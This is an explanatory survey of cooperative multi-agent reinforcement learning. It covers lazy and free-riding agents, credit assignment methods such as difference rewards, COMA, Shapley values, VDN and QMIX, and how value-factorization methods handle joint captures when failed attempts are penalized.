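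The comparison with greedy chasing makes this better evidence of collaboration than a high score alone. At equal speed, one pursuer in the mutual-reward team made most of the single-pursuer captures, while the other two drove the evader toward it.

Another experiment suggests that these roles helped. To distribute captures more fairly, Grupen and colleagues trained teams whose members all had the same policy parameters. Captures became much more even, but below a speed of 0.9 these teams' success fell far faster than it did for teams with separate policies. The researchers attribute this to the loss of roles. Identical parameters might also have limited the pursuers in other ways, but the result fits the pattern of captures.

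The findings don't contradict Zhao and colleagues', because the incentives were different. Grupen and colleagues gave every pursuer the full reward. The pursuers always moved at top speed and could choose only their direction, so none could save effort by resting. The slow pairs that divided their roles in *Collaborative hunting in artificial agents with deep reinforcement learning* also received full rewards and weren't penalized for moving. Shared rewards did badly when each predator got a fraction of the reward and was penalized for its own effort.

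Combining individual and team rewards might avoid both problems. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) compares predators evolved for individual success, team success or both, and suggests that some selfish selection may improve the group's behaviour. The intermediate selfish indices in Zhao and colleagues' study were also a compromise, but the most selfish predators in that study killed the most. Even at the intermediate indices, predators closer to the kill received larger rewards, so a distant blocker received less than the chaser it helped.

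### Why influence between pairs may fall as a team grows

In 2019, Army Research Laboratory researchers set out to study team size with CCM, their test of causal influence. They planned to add predators one at a time to a pursuit of a single prey and measure the influence between pairs. They hypothesized that the average influence would fall because coordination would be redistributed across more teammates. The study's abstract gives no result.

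Even if the average influence did fall, the larger teams might be collaborating just as much. Suppose each predator responds to one teammate with a strength of 0.6, on an invented scale, and ignores the rest. In a team of three, each predator has two teammates, so the average influence is 0.3. It falls to 0.12 in a team of six and 0.067 in a team of ten. Each predator still responds to one teammate as strongly as before, but the average includes more pairs that have no need to respond to each other.

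Pairwise scores can also miss a response to several teammates at once. For example, a predator might close in when two teammates are on opposite sides of the prey and wait when they are on the same side. If each teammate is equally likely to be on either side, independently of the other, then knowing one teammate's position doesn't help predict what the third predator will do, even though the two positions together determine it completely. A pairwise score would therefore show no dependence, however well the three hunted together.

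A lower average could also mean that some predators had stopped contributing. To tell these cases apart, researchers could remove one predator at a time and compare the lost captures with the effort saved. If the team loses a lot when an active predator leaves, that predator was useful even if its pairwise scores were low. If a predator already rests, researchers would instead have to make it chase and check whether the extra captures outweigh the extra effort. If they do, and the predator rests because its own share of the reward is too small, it is free riding.

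## Idle agents and credit assignment in large teams

A predator that rests because its share of each catch is too small is responding to its incentives. An agent can also idle when it would gain by working, because training never gave it a usable signal about how to help. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) call this the lazy agent problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. In their account, one agent learns a useful policy first. When the second agent explores, its mistakes get in the first one's way and lower the team reward, so the second agent learns to do little and never gets the practice it needs to become useful.

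They illustrate this with a two-player football team that trains on the number of goals it scores. Suppose the stronger player scores with 40% of shots and the weaker one with 10%. Each time the weaker player shoots instead of passing to the stronger one, the team can expect 0.1 goals instead of 0.4, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. This is the right choice for the next attack. But with practice the weaker player might also have reached 40%, and a team with two good scorers is harder to defend against. The reward for a single shot doesn't include this later benefit.

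### One working agent in a two-agent maze

Sunehag and colleagues trained pairs of agents in small grid mazes. In a task called Fetch, both agents start on one side of the map and collect items from the other side. The team gets 3 points when either agent picks up an item and 5 when either brings one back. The best plan is to alternate, with one agent reaching the pickup point as the other returns to the starting side. On the hardest map, a single narrow corridor connects the two sides, so a clumsy partner can block the way.

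The researchers compared nine designs on seven tasks, with ten training runs of 50,000 episodes for each. In some designs, agents learned independently from the team reward. In another, a central learner chose a joint action for both agents. Others used a value-decomposition network (VDN), which learns a separate value for each agent and adds them up. VDN teams did much better than the independent and central learners. In Fetch with one corridor, however, VDN agents with separate networks still had the lazy agent problem. Agents that shared one set of network weights did better, and those that also received a label identifying each agent learned the task perfectly.

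Sharing weights helps because the active agent's experience also trains its partner, but it can cause trouble when the agents have different roles. In another task, Checkers, one agent earned the team 10 points per apple and the other earned 1, and a shared network had difficulty fitting values on such different scales.

The evidence that agents were lazy is weaker than the evidence that VDN scores higher. The charts show team reward, and only one plot, of a successful Fetch team, separates the two agents' pick-ups and deliveries. A mediocre score could come from one busy agent and one idle one, or from two agents that constantly obstruct each other. Sunehag and colleagues state that one agent was lazy but don't report how much each one did.

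Their abstract attributes laziness to partial observability (each agent sees only part of the maze), but their football example doesn't depend on it. A weaker player who sees the whole pitch would still learn to stop shooting. Limited vision probably makes the problem worse, since an agent that can't see its teammate can't tell which rewards the teammate earned.

### Idling without an incentive to idle

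Lazy agents and free riders look the same to an observer, but different changes would get them to work. A lazy agent receives the whole team reward and would earn more if it learned to contribute, so it needs a clearer signal of how its own actions affect that reward. Better training would only teach a free rider to rest more reliably, because it gains by resting, so its reward would have to change.

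One could test for laziness by freezing the teammates and retraining only the idle agent, with the same reward and plenty of forced exploration. If the agent learns to contribute and keeps working, it was lazy. If it goes back to being idle after plenty of practice, idleness was probably its best response, either because it was free riding or because the team didn't need it. The test could miss some lazy agents. In the one-corridor maze, for example, the second agent may be unable to help until the first learns to make room for it.

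Researchers often confuse a lack of incentive with a poor learning signal. Mao, Gong and Xiao (2020) write in *Reward Design in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Packet Routing* that a shared reward leaves lazy agents with "no desire to optimize their policies". But the routers in their experiment lost nothing by acting, and none could gain by slacking under the shared reward, so a poor learning signal explains the results better.

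Each router in this experiment split traffic among several paths, and the aim was to keep the busiest link in the network from overloading. When the reward depended on the busiest link anywhere in the network, 30% of training runs converged for a simple network, 30% for a moderate one and 10% for a complex one. When the reward depended only on a router's own links, 50%, 40% and 30% of runs converged. The researchers also added the network-wide reward to a reward based on all the links a router could send traffic over, and gradually reduced the weight of the latter. With this combination, 90%, 90% and 50% of runs converged.

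Each condition had ten runs, so the 10% figure represents a single run, and Mao and colleagues call their experiments preliminary. They also don't measure whether any router idled. Still, the results suggest that agents can learn more easily from a partly local reward than from the true objective. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between learnability and factoredness. A reward has high *learnability* when it depends mostly on the agent's own actions, and high *factoredness* when actions that raise it also raise the team's reward. A team reward has perfect factoredness, but its learnability falls as the team grows.

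### How the signal weakens as teams grow

The coin-tossing proof by Lowe and colleagues suggests that each added agent halves the probability that a single trial will push learning in the right direction.

The proof needs a correction because it uses a different reward from the proposition. In the proposition, the agents are rewarded when they all choose the same action, whether 0 or 1. From a random start, the two rewarded outcomes favor equal and opposite updates that cancel out, so no update direction is right and the probability of choosing a right one is zero. The result does hold for the reward used in the proof, which is given only when every agent chooses 1.

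If agent *i* chooses 1 with probability θ, its estimate of how to change θ from a single trial is

$$\hat g_i=R\left(\frac{a_i}{\theta_i}-\frac{1-a_i}{1-\theta_i}\right)$$

where *R* is 1 if every agent chose 1 and 0 otherwise. From a random start, with θ at 0.5, the estimate is 2 after a success and 0 after a failure. Most trials therefore teach the agents nothing, but no trial teaches them the wrong thing. The average of the estimate divided by its standard deviation, a measure of signal against noise, is 0.38 for three agents and 0.03 for ten.

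This makes the proof more an example of rare rewards than of credit assignment. Whenever the team succeeds, every agent has done its part, so no agent gets credit for a teammate's work. The proof also describes only the first step of learning. Once each of ten agents chooses 1 with probability 0.9, the team succeeds in 35% of trials. Lowe and colleagues use the example to motivate their centralized critic, but such a critic can't learn that the winning combination earns a reward until the agents have tried it.

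A different example isolates the credit problem. Suppose each of N agents tosses a coin to decide whether to work or rest, and each one that works earns the team 1 point. An agent can estimate the value of its own work by comparing the average team reward when it works with the average when it rests. The true difference is 1 point, but its teammates' choices blur the comparison. After *n* trials, half of them spent working, the standard error of the estimate is

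$$\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{n}}$$

Reducing this error to half a point takes 8 trials in a team of three, 36 in a team of ten and 396 in a team of a hundred. The number of trials grows in proportion to the number of teammates, which is much slower than the exponential growth in the proof. Large teams are hardest to train when a reward requires many agents to do the right thing at once.

A single trial can mislead an agent in this second example. If the agent rests while most of its teammates work, the reward is high, so it may learn to rest. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) describes the same difficulty in deep learning, where teammates' exploration makes each agent's learning signal very noisy, especially in large teams.

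### Comparing an action with its alternatives

A *difference reward* removes much of this noise. It compares the team reward with what the team would have earned if one agent had taken some default action instead:

$$D_i=r(s,\mathbf a)-r(s,(\mathbf a_{-i},c_i))$$

Here **a** is the joint action, **a** with the index −*i* denotes the actions of everyone except agent *i*, and *c* is the default action. If the default in the coin-toss example is to rest, the difference reward is 1 when the agent works and 0 when it rests, whatever its teammates do, so the agent no longer needs hundreds of trials. It also can't raise its own reward at the team's expense, because its action has no effect on the second term.

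It is hard to find out what would have happened if an agent had taken a default action instead, because researchers usually need a simulator that can replay the step separately for each agent. They also have to choose the default action. Resting is a natural default for a predator, but a car in traffic could default to braking or holding its speed, and the choice would greatly change how much credit the car gets.

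The method that Foerster and colleagues propose, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), replaces the simulator with a centralized critic and the default action with an average. The critic estimates the value *Q* of the team's joint action. COMA then compares this with the average over everything the agent might have done, weighted by how likely its policy π was to do it:

$$A_i=Q(s,\mathbf a)-\sum_{a_i'}\pi_i(a_i'\mid h_i)\,Q(s,(\mathbf a_{-i},a_i'))$$

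Here, *h* is what the agent has observed and done so far. Suppose a predator's teammate is chasing the prey, and the predator can block, chase or rest. The critic's estimates for the three joint actions are 12, 4 and 2, and the predator chooses them with probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50% under its current policy. The average is 5, so blocking scores +7, chasing −1 and resting −3. Chasing has a positive estimated value, but COMA discourages it because that value is below the policy's average.

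The weighted average of these three scores is zero, so subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the expected direction of learning. The calculation also needs little compute, because the critic takes the teammates' actions as inputs and produces one value for each action a single agent can take. With ten agents and five actions each, the critic needs five outputs instead of nearly ten million.

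COMA depends on how well its critic has learned. An agent that almost always rests produces little data about what would happen if it moved, so the critic's values for its other actions may be poor guesses. COMA may therefore help least with a lazy agent that has already stopped exploring. Foerster and colleagues report that COMA performed significantly better on average in StarCraft combat than other multi-agent actor-critic methods, and that its best teams were competitive with central controllers that saw the whole battlefield. These results don't establish that the units shared the work more evenly.

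Foerster and colleagues also write that MADDPG does not address credit assignment. That claim seems too strong, because MADDPG also varies one agent's action while the teammates' actions stay fixed. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) notes that MADDPG is no longer widely used, though centralized critics still are.

### When two agents could do the same job

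Difference rewards work poorly when teammates can replace each other. Suppose a capture is worth 12 points and requires a chaser and at least one blocker. A team of four predators catches the prey with one chaser and two blockers while the fourth predator sits in a corner.

If the default action is to rest, the chaser's difference reward is 12, because the capture would have failed without the chaser. Each blocker gets 0, because the other blocker would have been enough. The predator in the corner also gets 0.

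The *Shapley values* that Heuillet and colleagues use also take smaller teams into account. For a team of any size, they average what each agent adds when the members join one at a time, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq \mathcal N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

Here 𝒩 is the full team of N agents, *S* is a group that doesn't include agent *i*, and *v* is the reward that a group earns while everyone else rests. The chaser makes the capture possible if at least one blocker has joined before it, which happens in two thirds of the orders. A blocker makes it possible only if the chaser has already joined and the other blocker has not, which happens in one sixth of the orders.

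| Predator | Difference reward | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Chaser | 12 | 8 |
| First blocker | 0 | 2 |
| Second blocker | 0 | 2 |
| Idle predator | 0 | 0 |

The difference reward gives each of the two blockers the same credit as an idle predator. If both blockers learn from it at the same time, neither has a reason to keep blocking, and the team may lose the capture when both stop. COMA has the same weakness because it also changes one agent's action while holding the others fixed.

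The Shapley values separate the blockers from the idle predator, but they aren't always better for training. If blocking used up 1 point, the team would do best with only one blocker, but both would keep blocking because each would receive a credit of 2, which is more than the point used up.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A team of four has 16 possible groups, and a team of 60 has about 10¹⁸. Heuillet and colleagues therefore estimate the values from a random sample. They tested this on social dilemmas, in which what is good for one agent can be bad for the group, and on the family of environments that includes Lowe and colleagues' pursuit task. They report that the estimates successfully measured each agent's contribution. They used the values to explain trained teams, so the results don't show whether training on these values prevents idling. A value near zero also wouldn't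 distinguish a lazy agent from a free rider.

### Learning to divide the team's value

VDN avoids calculating alternatives. It assumes that the value of a joint action is roughly a sum with one part for each agent:

$$Q_{\text{tot}}(\mathbf h,\mathbf a)\approx\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q_i(h_i,a_i)$$

During training, VDN compares the sum of the agents' values with the reward the team received and passes the error back to each agent's part. Nobody specifies how to divide the reward. Suppose one agent in Fetch delivers an item for 5 points while its partner turns around in an empty corridor. If the partner were an independent learner, it would raise its value for turning around. With VDN, once the first agent's part correctly predicts the 5 points, no error remains and the partner's values don't change.

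Both parts may rise after the first few deliveries, before the network has learned which agent earned the points. But the partner will also turn around in that corridor when nobody delivers anything, which lowers its value again. In the team that Sunehag and colleagues plotted, each agent's part generally rose before that agent's own pick-ups and deliveries.

After training, each agent picks the action with the highest value in its own part, and together these actions maximize the sum. *Learning to Coordinate via Multiple Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls this requirement Individual-Global-Max and treats it as the common basis of VDN and its successors. The paper also says that lazy agents often result when each agent's values are learned independently, whereas Sunehag and colleagues first described them under central control.

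The individual values that VDN adds together don't reliably measure each agent's contribution, because adding 5 to one agent's values and subtracting 5 from another's leaves the total unchanged. A sum also can't represent an action whose value depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. Blocking may be valuable when the partner chases and worthless when the partner rests, but VDN has to give blocking the same value in both cases unless the agent's observations tell them apart.

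QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the sum with a neural network that mixes the agents' values. Its only restriction is that raising one agent's value must never lower the total:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i}\ge 0\quad\text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX combines the agents' individual values into a team value that never falls when one agent's value rises, so each agent can choose its own best action without consulting the others. The way the values are combined can change with the state, so a predator close to the prey can count for more than one on the far side of the arena. During training, the error that reaches an agent is proportional to the slope of the team value with respect to that agent's value. If this slope is close to zero in some states, the agent learns almost nothing there, so QMIX could in principle keep a lazy agent idle. Because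 the slope can't be negative, QMIX also can't represent some of the team values that joint captures require, which matters most when failed attempts bring a penalty.

### Withholding rewards from bystanders

The remedies so far do not explain how to find lazy agents in practice. In *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2023) counted each agent's actions. In a StarCraft battle with five units on each side and few intermediate rewards, only two of five independent learners learned to shoot. The other three roamed while the team collected its reward.

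One remedy is to give the team reward only to agents that helped cause it. This method replaces the reward *r* in the ordinary Q-learning update with *c* × *r*, where *c* is 1 if the agent's observations caused the reward and 0 otherwise. The definition of cause comes from Granger causality, a test from economics. One time series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other.

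In the first version of the method, the researchers replace this test with a rule they write for each task. Their predator-prey task has four predators and two prey on a 14×14 grid, and a capture takes two predators at once. A predator receives the reward for a capture only if it had at least one prey in view just before. In the StarCraft battles, a unit receives the reward for its own or a teammate's hit only if an enemy is within its sight range at the time.

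These rules identify bystanders only roughly. A predator that watches a capture without moving gets the full reward, while one that drove the prey toward its teammates and then lost sight of it gets nothing. Granger causality would not fully solve this, because what a passive observer sees can help predict a capture. A test of causation in the everyday sense would change the predator's actions and check whether the capture still happened, as a difference reward does.

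Even so, the rules seem to have helped. On average over six runs, agents trained with them learned the predator-prey task sooner than QMIX agents, and ordinary independent learners stayed slightly behind. The effect was larger in Lumberjacks, where some trees take several agents to cut down. Ordinary independent learners failed to reach a good score, while QMIX solved the task easily and agents with the causal rule eventually matched it.

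Pina and colleagues then trained a neural network to detect causes without hand-written rules. It takes in the observations of all agents as well as the team reward, so the agents no longer learn from local information alone. The researchers measured its accuracy by how often it agreed with their rules:

| Task | Agreement with the rule | Credit where the rule gave none | No credit where the rule gave it |
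|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 68% | 29% | 3% |
| Lumberjacks | 67% | 28% | 5% |
| StarCraft, three units a side | 95% | 4% | 1% |
| StarCraft, five units a side | 87% | 12% | 1% |

In predator-prey and Lumberjacks, most errors gave an agent credit it hadn't earned under the rule. The researchers consider these errors less harmful because the agent then learns as an independent learner. But the table doesn't separate correct decisions to give credit from correct decisions to withhold it, so it doesn't show whether 68% is better than the result of crediting every agent every time.

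The behaviour counts are more convincing. With the learned detector, all five StarCraft units fired shots, and the predators caught prey in more equal numbers. *Causality Detection for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a shorter account by the same researchers, also reports more balanced participation with the hand-written predator-prey rule. Equal numbers do not always mean better teamwork, since a good blocker may catch few prey, and a unit that never shoots might still draw enemy fire. Removing the three roaming units from the battle and comparing the team's results would show whether they were doing anything useful.

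### Sixty predators that could communicate

Agents in large teams can also tell each other what they intend to do. Jiang and Lu (2018) tested this in *Learning Attentional Communication for Multi-Agent Cooperation* with 60 predators chasing 20 faster prey. The test is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how little a high score can reveal about how a large team behaves.

Their method, ATOC, gives every agent the same policy network. Every 15 steps, each agent decides whether to form a group with some of the agents near it. Members of a group exchange summaries of what they see and plan to do, and then adjust their actions. To train this decision, ATOC compares the group's estimated values with and without communication:

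$$\Delta Q=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{j\in G}\big[Q(o_j,a_j)-Q(o_j,\bar a_j)\big]$$

Here *G* is the group, *o* is what a member observes, *a* is its action after communicating, and *a* with a bar is the action it would have taken without communicating. The calculation resembles a difference reward, but it evaluates a conversation instead of an agent.

In Jiang and Lu's pursuit task, a predator earned 10 points when it touched a prey, and its teammates earned nothing. This removed most of the credit assignment problem, but a predator also gained nothing by driving prey toward its teammates. Predators trained with ATOC scored higher than those trained with three other methods, including a version of DDPG without communication. Jiang and Lu conclude that ATOC leads to better cooperation. However, they report only scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and they left the pursuit task out of their video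 because viewers couldn't tell the methods apart.

Two other tasks provide better evidence. In one, 50 agents had to spread out over 50 landmarks. ATOC agents occupied 92% of the landmarks, but only 40% when communication was switched off after training. DDPG agents occupied 22%. The ATOC agents clearly relied on communication, although some of the drop may reflect a lack of practice without it.

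In the other task, 50 agents with a shared reward pushed a ball 200 times as heavy as a single agent toward a target. ATOC agents divided the work: some pushed the ball, some steered it, and some slowed it as it approached the target. DDPG agents nearly all pushed from the same side and repeatedly sent the ball past the target. The DDPG agents were all active, so counting idle agents would not have revealed their failure to coordinate. The pursuit experiment has no comparable description of roles and no test with communication switched off.

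### Whether joint actions rule out a central controller

Researchers often justify training agents separately by pointing to the large number of joint actions. *Efficient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning by Planning* (2024) puts this number at about 10⁴² for one StarCraft battle with 27 units, compared with about 300 possible moves in Go. In *Is an Exponentially Growing Action Space Really That Bad?*, de Kock, Pretorius and Shock (2025) tested whether having so many joint actions makes central control fail in practice.

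The researchers used PPO both for a central controller that picks a joint action and for agents that learn independently. They first tested these on games with a single decision, two to seven agents and two to eight actions per agent. The largest game has about 2.1 million joint actions. With enough training, the central controllers found the best joint action, while the independent learners ended up with worse ones. Training ran for up to 200 million steps, enough to try every joint action in the largest game about 95 times on average. By contrast, Atif and colleagues' central learners never tried most of the joint actions on their larger grid.

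Central controllers were competitive in small foraging tasks, but they lost their advantage in more complex tasks such as simulated warehouses and StarCraft-like battles, where they learned slowly and used a lot of memory. De Kock and colleagues conclude that these controllers are effective only at a small scale.

This conclusion may apply mainly to controllers that treat every joint action as a separate option. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a central policy with a built-in symmetry, so that if two agents swap observations, they also swap actions. It reports matching the best existing results on the warehouse benchmark. VDN agents with shared weights have the same symmetry, and Sunehag and colleagues recommended this symmetry as a protection against lazy agents.

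A symmetric policy can't keep an agent permanently idle based on its place in the list, but it can still leave any agent idle in particular situations. For example, if every robot in a warehouse waits whenever a teammate is closer to the shelves, one robot might make most of the deliveries. Counting each robot's deliveries would show whether this happens, but de Kock and colleagues report only the team's return and the memory each method used.

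## Predators that avoid joint captures when failed attempts are punished

Failing to work together lowers a team's score when a catch takes two predators and a lone attempt loses points. In *Deep Coordination Graphs*, Böhmer, Kurin and Whiteson (2019) built such a task, with eight predators and eight prey on a 10×10 grid. A predator next to a prey can choose a "catch" action. If two predators choose it for the same prey at the same step, the team gains 10 points. The prey and both predators then leave the grid, so the team can make at most four catches and score 40. If only one predator tries, the team loses *p* points. When *p* was 2, three standard methods scored 0 because their predators had learned not to attempt catches.

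### Why trying looks bad with an unpredictable partner

Suppose two predators are next to the same prey. Neither can move into the prey's cell, so each has at most five options: three moves, staying still and catching. Early in training the partner picks at random and joins a catch one time in five. If only the predator that tries alone pays the penalty, trying is worth on average

$$\tfrac15\times 10-\tfrac45\,p=2-0.8p$$

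and doing something else is worth 0. Trying looks good when *p* is 2 (+0.4) and bad when *p* is 3 (−0.4), although the joint catch is the best outcome in both cases. This is *relative overgeneralization*, a preference for a safe action over a better joint one that looks bad when averaged over what teammates might do.

In Böhmer and colleagues' task the whole team pays the penalty, so a predator that holds back also loses points when its partner tries alone. If the partner tries with probability *q*, the advantage of trying over holding back is

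$$10q-p\,(1-2q)$$

When *q* is one fifth, attempting a capture is the better choice until the penalty *p* reaches about 3.3. But *q* changes as the partner learns. If the partner comes to prefer other actions and picks at random only 5% of the time, it attempts a capture only 1% of the time, and a penalty of just over 0.1 is enough to make an attempt the worse choice. Each predator's caution gives the other a reason to be cautious, so a few bad experiences early in training can end joint captures.

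Game theorists call this problem the stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can get something smaller alone. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Papoudakis and Albrecht, 2022) uses a version in which each hunter gets 4 if both go for the stag and 2 if both play safe. If only one goes for the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Against a partner who chooses at random, going for the stag earns 2 on average and playing safe earns 2.5.

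Both hunters going for the stag is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both playing safe. Neither hunter is free riding, since a hunter whose partner goes for the stag scores more by joining in. When both play safe, each gets 2 points, so an observer who didn't know that 4 was possible might see nothing wrong. The failure is easy to spot in the punished capture task only because the safe choice scores zero.

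### What individual values leave out

For two predators next to a prey, the immediate team rewards are:

| | Partner tries | Partner does something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Predator tries** | 10 | −*p* |
| **Predator does something else** | −*p* | 0 |

VDN estimates the team's value by adding up one value per agent, so the two diagonals of any table it produces have the same total. Here one diagonal adds up to 10 and the other to −2*p*, so no set of individual values can reproduce the table.

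QMIX is more flexible, but it requires that the team value never fall when one agent's value rises. A predator must therefore rank its own actions in the same order whatever its partner does. In this table the correct order changes, because attempting a capture is the better action if the partner also attempts it and the worse one if the partner doesn't. Seeing the partner doesn't solve this, because both predators choose at the same moment.

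The predators could still act well without communicating. Two predators next to the same prey can always see each other, because each has a 5×5 field of view, so each could attempt a capture whenever it sees a partner next to the prey. VDN and QMIX can both produce this rule, but it is difficult to learn.

A method that can't represent a table exactly has to approximate it, and the approximation may or may not favour the right action. Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, tested this on a game with one decision and these team rewards:

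| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

After 20,000 steps of random play, QMIX estimated the value of every outcome involving A at −8.08, about the average of their payoffs (one 8 and four −12s). It estimated the other outcomes at near 0, so it chose one of those and missed the payoff of 8. VDN also failed to choose the outcome that paid 8.

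*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) uses the same game to argue that QMIX can choose wrongly even with perfect data and unlimited computation. The game needs a slightly harsher penalty to support this claim. The approximation printed in the paper values the joint choice of A at −12 instead of 8, and its total squared error is 400. QMIX could instead value that joint choice at 8 and everything else at −6, which gives the right choice with an error of only 288, so the trained QMIX had missed a better approximation. If the −12s were −14s, the best approximation with A on top would have an error of 392, against 387 for one that ranks A last, and the claim would hold.

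The result also depends on how often the agents take each joint action. *Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that training weights the error on each joint action by how often it occurs, so the value of a rare joint catch has little influence on the fit. In the capture task with a penalty of 2, a perfectly fitted QMIX would choose to catch if each predator tried one time in five, but not if each tried one time in a hundred.

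### Separating the joint value from the individual ones

Son and colleagues' method, QTRAN, learns the value of joint actions in a separate network with no restriction on its form. The individual values only have to lead the agents to the best joint action. If the agents see everything, the condition is

$$\sum_i Q_i(a_i)-Q(\mathbf a)\;\begin{cases}=0 & \text{for the joint action the agents choose}\\ \ge 0 & \text{for every other joint action}\end{cases}$$

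QTRAN's sum can be far too high for a bad joint action as long as it doesn't exceed the sum for the best one. In the game above, it overestimated some mismatched choices by 18 points, but the joint choice of A still had the highest sum, at 8.00.

In Son and colleagues' predator-prey task, two predators chased one prey, or four chased two. The team earned 1 point when at least two predators caught a prey at the same time and lost 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points, depending on the experiment, when one caught it alone. At the lowest penalty, VDN and QMIX learned to hunt, but more slowly than QTRAN. At the higher penalties, pairs trained with VDN or QMIX coordinated only partly, and teams of four trained with either method ran away from the prey.

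QTRAN also had trouble in the hardest setting, with four predators and a penalty of 1.5. Its basic version never reached a positive score. A stricter version, which computes the joint value of every alternative action for each agent, was still improving as training approached 10 million steps. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that QTRAN's proofs don't establish that it can represent every task in which individual choices could produce the best joint action, although some readers have thought they do.

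### Values for pairs of agents

A deep coordination graph (DCG), the method that Böhmer and colleagues propose, keeps a value for each agent and adds a payoff for each linked pair:

$$Q(s,\mathbf a)=\frac1N\sum_i f_i(a_i)+\frac1{|\mathcal E|}\sum_{\{i,j\}\in\mathcal E} f_{ij}(a_i,a_j)$$

Here 𝓔 is the set of links. A pair's payoff can represent the whole two-predator table, including the flip. The agents choose a joint action by passing messages along the links. For each action the receiver could take, a message contains an estimate of how well the sender's side of the graph could do in response.

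Eight predators with six actions each have about 1.7 million joint actions. Using a payoff table for every pair of predators requires 28 tables with 36 entries each, or 1,008 values. One neural network produces all the tables, so experience with one pair also trains the others. The number of pairs grows with the square of the team size, much more slowly than the number of joint actions. But even after training, the agents need to exchange messages or have a central controller.

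Without a penalty, DCG and VDN did equally well. That result is weak evidence of coordination, because a predator that loses nothing by trying can choose "catch" whenever it is next to a prey, and sometimes a partner will choose it at the same time. As the penalty rose, VDN became unreliable, and at 1.5 it failed completely. At a penalty of 2, VDN, QMIX and independent Q-learners all scored 0, while DCG with every pair of agents linked came close to the maximum in every run. QTRAN also learned the task but needed more experience.

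Teams whose graphs had fewer links, such as a line, a ring or a star, were near-perfect in some runs and scored 0 in others. Böhmer and colleagues suggest that in the failed runs the early catches happened between predators that shared no link. The predators then stopped trying, so the linked pairs never learned the value of a joint catch. Most of the variation came from whether a team hunted at all, so averaging these runs would wrongly make the teams look moderately skilled.

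### Giving good joint actions more weight

Rashid and colleagues keep QMIX's individual values but change how much each error counts. They also learn an unrestricted joint value, and give full weight to joint actions that might be better than the current choice and a smaller weight, α, to the others. In the three-action game, if the joint choice of A has full weight and the rest have a weight of 0.1, the approximation that ranks A first has a weighted error of 28.8, compared with 114 for the one that ranks A last.

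Both versions of weighted QMIX solved Böhmer and colleagues' task at a penalty of 2, faster than QTRAN. MADDPG and QPLEX failed, even though QPLEX can represent any joint value, so an unrestricted value function is not enough to solve the task. MADDPG's critic can represent the value of every pair of predator actions, but the algorithm improves each actor against the actions its teammates usually take, which probably reintroduces the averaging over their actions.

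After training, the agents still choose their actions separately, so weighted QMIX needs no messages between them. But its extra networks can reduce performance on other tasks. On one difficult StarCraft map, both weighted versions did worse than ordinary QMIX until the researchers redesigned the joint value network.

Rashid and colleagues also prove that, in an idealized setting, a small enough α always gives the best joint action the highest team value. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the agents drift away from the best joint action whatever α is. Ties seem to explain the conflict. Two joint actions can share the highest team value while the individual values, which the agents use to choose their actions, lead them to the worse one.

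### Assuming that teammates will cooperate

Pareto actor-critic, which Christianos and colleagues introduced, removes the average over teammates altogether. When an agent evaluates an action, it assumes that its teammates will respond with whatever is best for it:

$$\max_{\mathbf a_{-i}} Q(s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})$$

If an agent assumes that its teammates will do their part in the best joint action, going for the stag in the stag hunt is worth 4 and playing safe is worth 3. In the capture task, attempting a capture is worth 10 and holding back is worth 0, regardless of the penalty for failed attempts. The assumption is reasonable when all agents want the same outcome, since a teammate that knows the best joint action has no reason to avoid it. It would fail if a teammate were a free rider.

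Christianos and colleagues tested Pareto actor-critic on a foraging task where two agents earned 1 point for collecting food at the same time and lost 0.6 for a failed attempt. Only Pareto actor-critic and a variant of it scored well above zero, while VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and QPLEX did not. In a second task, two agents had to push a boulder together and lost 0.1 points for pushing alone. Pareto actor-critic scored below zero for the first half of training on this task, apparently because it kept attempting joint pushes that hadn't yet worked. VDN and QMIX also learned to finish the task, but they lost more points to mistakes.

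The search for the teammates' best response requires much more computation as the team grows. With six actions each, an agent has 36 combinations to check in a team of three and about 280,000 in a team of eight. The variant that needs less computation estimates the maximum with a coordination graph. With three foragers, it scored about 0.6, while the full method scored close to 1. The researchers take the lower score to mean that the variant couldn't collect food that needed all three agents.

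Like Atif and colleagues' joint-execution predators, optimistic agents have to agree on one of several equally good plans. In one game, agents lost 100 points if they mixed two such plans. Agents trained with Friends Q-learning, an older method with the same optimistic assumption, sometimes mixed them, while those trained with Pareto actor-critic settled on one of the good plans.

### Making joint attempts more common

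Zhang and colleagues change only how VDN and QMIX agents explore. Each agent keeps a second set of values that can rise but never fall, so they track the best return each action has led to. When the agent explores, it uses these values instead of choosing uniformly at random. After one successful joint catch, both predators have a high value for "catch" in this second set, and later failures don't lower it.

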